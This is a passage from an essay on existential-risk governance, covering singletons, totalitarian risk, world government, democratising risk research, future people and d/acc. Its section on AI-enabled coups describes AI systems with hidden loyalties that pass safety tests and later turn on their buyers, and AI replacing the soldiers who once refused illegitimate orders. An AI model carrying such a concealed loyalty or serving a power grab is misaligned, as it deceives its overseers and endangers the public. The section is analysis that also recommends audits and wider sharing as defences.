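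All of these can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop an arms race, or prevent the first country to develop superintelligence from using it against the rest. It would not need to interfere much in daily life, and it could contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

The danger of a singleton is that a bad one would have no rivals. When an ordinary state adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. He suggested that a good one might keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution.

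In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered how likely such a tyranny is. Totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of life, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan cites estimates of 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. But these regimes did not stay that extreme for long. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

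Caplan saw succession as the weak point of totalitarianism. When a founder who believes in the cause dies, the successors care less about it, partly because they can see that freer countries are richer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how this could change. Medicine might keep leaders alive for much longer, surveillance might expose dissent earlier, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no freer neighbours.

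On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the chapter, he put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He feared that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes would bring about something worse.

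Compare these guesses with Ord's estimate of one in six per century. At that rate, a catastrophe within a thousand years is 84 per cent likely. A world government that removed this risk but brought a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny would then be the better choice, even for someone who thought the tyranny as bad as extinction. If the risk is only 1 per cent per century, the chance of catastrophe over the same period is about 10 per cent, and world government would be the worse choice. The two dangers are about equal when the risk is 3 per cent per century. These comparisons favour world government too much, because no government could remove the whole risk. A tyranny might even add to it. Caplan pointed out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

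Hughes (2008) responded to such worries in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that "there are also risks of anarchy". He thought that people who study catastrophes had a libertarian bias and should take global governance more seriously. The legal scholar Ilya Somin disagrees, although he supports globalisation. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, he argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving abroad, and that voters, who already know little about national politics, would know even less about world politics.

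A body can have worldwide authority without being a world government. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, and an agency that inspected data centres or uranium plants would not need to collect taxes or run schools. Somin's objection applies much less to such an agency than to the Panopticon, where it applies fully because a government that can see what everyone is doing can use that knowledge for any purpose.

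### Seizing power with AI

Tyranny could also come from a much smaller group than a world government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or just one, take over even an established democracy.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev tried to take over the Soviet Union and, as Bostrom notes, at one point held all three of its nuclear briefcases. But elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials might carry out such an order.

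Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her alone. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could have sole access to AI far better than any human at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gain power gradually.

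The last possibility is a problem for plans to put the most capable AI into a single international project, since the people running the project would have that kind of access. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. But sharing too widely would make it easier for terrorists to get dangerous abilities. A project could reduce this risk by letting courts, legislatures and other member states use and inspect its models without giving them copies of the weights.

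### Who defines the risks

Whoever has the power to prevent catastrophes must first decide what counts as one. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small, unrepresentative group has been making that decision. They say the group's outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach," combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that exploring enhanced forms of human life is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that more wellbeing in the universe is better, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism holds that in at least some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp say that not every author they discuss accepts all three.

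Suppose people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years but invent little. Under Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of them men. Neither survey shows what the general public thinks about the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on it.

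Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's strategy, in which humanity reaches existential security first and works out its potential afterwards, during the long reflection. An existential risk is a threat to that potential, so they argue that nobody can tell whether the world is secure without some idea of what the potential is. They consider the reply that an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter would rule out nearly every future anyone wants, and accept it for extinction but not for much else. Ord, for example, sees a world that gave up further technological progress as a possible dystopia, while others would see it as a sensible precaution.

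The same assumptions affect the remedies. Cremer and Kemp complain that *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe, when people could instead delay the technology, stop it or put it under democratic control. They see no good evidence that speeding up some technologies and slowing others is easier than a ban. They cite weather warfare as an example of restraint. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed further work. This is weak evidence about AI, because changing the weather had doubtful military value and offered little profit.

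Cremer and Kemp's strongest evidence concerns emergency powers. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the legal basis for mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Governments may claim more powers when a disaster is going badly for other reasons, so the powers did not necessarily cause the deaths. But the history shows that fear can help governments concentrate power, and fear of extinction could have an even stronger effect.

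Cremer and Kemp answer the objection that scholars only write papers by noting that existential risk has appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, that a British prime minister has cited Ord, and that think tanks pass the field's advice to ministers. Another objection is that Cremer and Kemp misread Bostrom when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay with a similar complaint, objected that Bostrom analyses such measures without advocating them. That is true of Bostrom's paper as a whole, but its opening summary for policymakers says that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need worldwide surveillance, and does not mention tyranny. A minister who read only the summary could reasonably take it as advice.

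People can also care about extinction without holding techno-utopian views. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on prevention rests on the lives of people already born. Cremer and Kemp would probably welcome this, since they agree that many moral theories condemn extinction. They want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from what future would be best.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is more democracy, through surveys, a more varied group of researchers, and assemblies of ordinary citizens that would have to approve policies for reducing risk. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, citing a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed whether that model applies to real groups. Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, but voters have no experience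 of extinction, as they do of famine and war. Citizens' assemblies may do better, because people often become more willing to act after studying a subject together, as happened in several assemblies on climate change.

An assembly for the whole world is possible on a small scale. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change before a UN conference. Governments were free to ignore them. A body with real authority would need the consent of the same states that have refused to accept inspectors or ratify treaties.

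### Who counts as humanity

Even a perfect vote of everyone alive would leave out most of those whose interests Bostrom had in mind, including descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens*. He wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out such a change in human biology might be an existential catastrophe. Those protecting humanity could therefore see a person's wish to keep the species much as it is as part of the danger. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the risks to existing humans, because researchers can ask those people what they want.

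Defining humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" also makes it unclear whether an AI that killed everyone would have made humanity extinct. A reader of the early draft *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity* pointed out that such an AI would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. If a machine counts as life, intelligent life might then not have gone extinct. Bostrom's definition of existential risk still covers the case, but only through its other half, the destruction of the potential for "desirable" development. Someone has to judge whether what the AI does afterwards is desirable.

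Future people cannot vote, so someone alive now has to speak for them. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the interests of future generations, though the bodies can reject the advice if they explain why. Israel's parliament set up a similar office in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later. In Yahaba, a town in Japan, organisers asked some residents in 2015 to plan as if they were living in 2060, and those residents proposed bolder long-term policies than people who spoke for themselves. All these arrangements depend on present voters, who can end them at any time. Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would be no better, because whoever spoke for them would decide everything. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, the living would have less than one vote in a million.

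Animals have no vote and are not part of humanity on either definition. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom observed that technology has plainly improved human lives but that its overall effect on animals is harder to judge, because so many suffer in factory farms. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. A future that spread factory farming to other planets could count as a success if only human interests matter, but as an enormous disaster if animals matter too. More democracy would not settle this, because animals would still depend on voters who eat meat.

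Digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, raise the opposite difficulty, because they might soon outnumber everyone else if they could vote. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but they account for most of the lives in the largest estimates of the future population. If a thousand digital minds and all their copies each made one copy a year, there would be more than 8 billion of them in 23 years. Shulman and Bostrom discussed this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). One vote per mind would give power to whoever could pay for the most copies, but denying digital minds the vote might leave most of the world's conscious beings without a say.

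### Spreading defences instead of power

If nobody can be trusted to govern for such a varied group, it may be better to make people harder to harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls the approach "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and the *d* also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but also seeks defences that do not put anyone in charge.

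Buterin argues that people stay free more easily where defence is easier than attack, as in Switzerland, where mountains helped small communities govern themselves. His examples of defensive technologies include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software that can be mathematically proven secure, and social media tools that let users with different politics correct false claims together.

The approach is well suited to disease. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters, ultraviolet lamps and masks prevent 70 per cent of infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. This can work without perfect protection in any building, and without governments knowing who released the germ. The commenter who defended Bostrom similarly argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could counter a biological threat without mass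 surveillance.

Partial protection is of little use when a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe, and no filter stops a nuclear explosion. In 2002 Bostrom thought that a machine able to copy itself and consume the biosphere would be much easier to build than a defence against it, which would be a kind of planet-wide immune system. Whoever controlled that system might have as much power as a world government. In 2019 he accepted that developing defences first can buy time, but said this could not by itself solve a problem where attackers keep the advantage however advanced technology becomes.

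Nobody knows how many future technologies will be like germs in this respect and how many like bombs. Buterin allowed for the worse case in a follow-up essay in January 2025, suggesting that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Under his proposal, large AI chips would work only if three international bodies each approved their use every week. This would be a form of central control, but the bodies could not single out one company or country, because their approval would cover all the chips or none.
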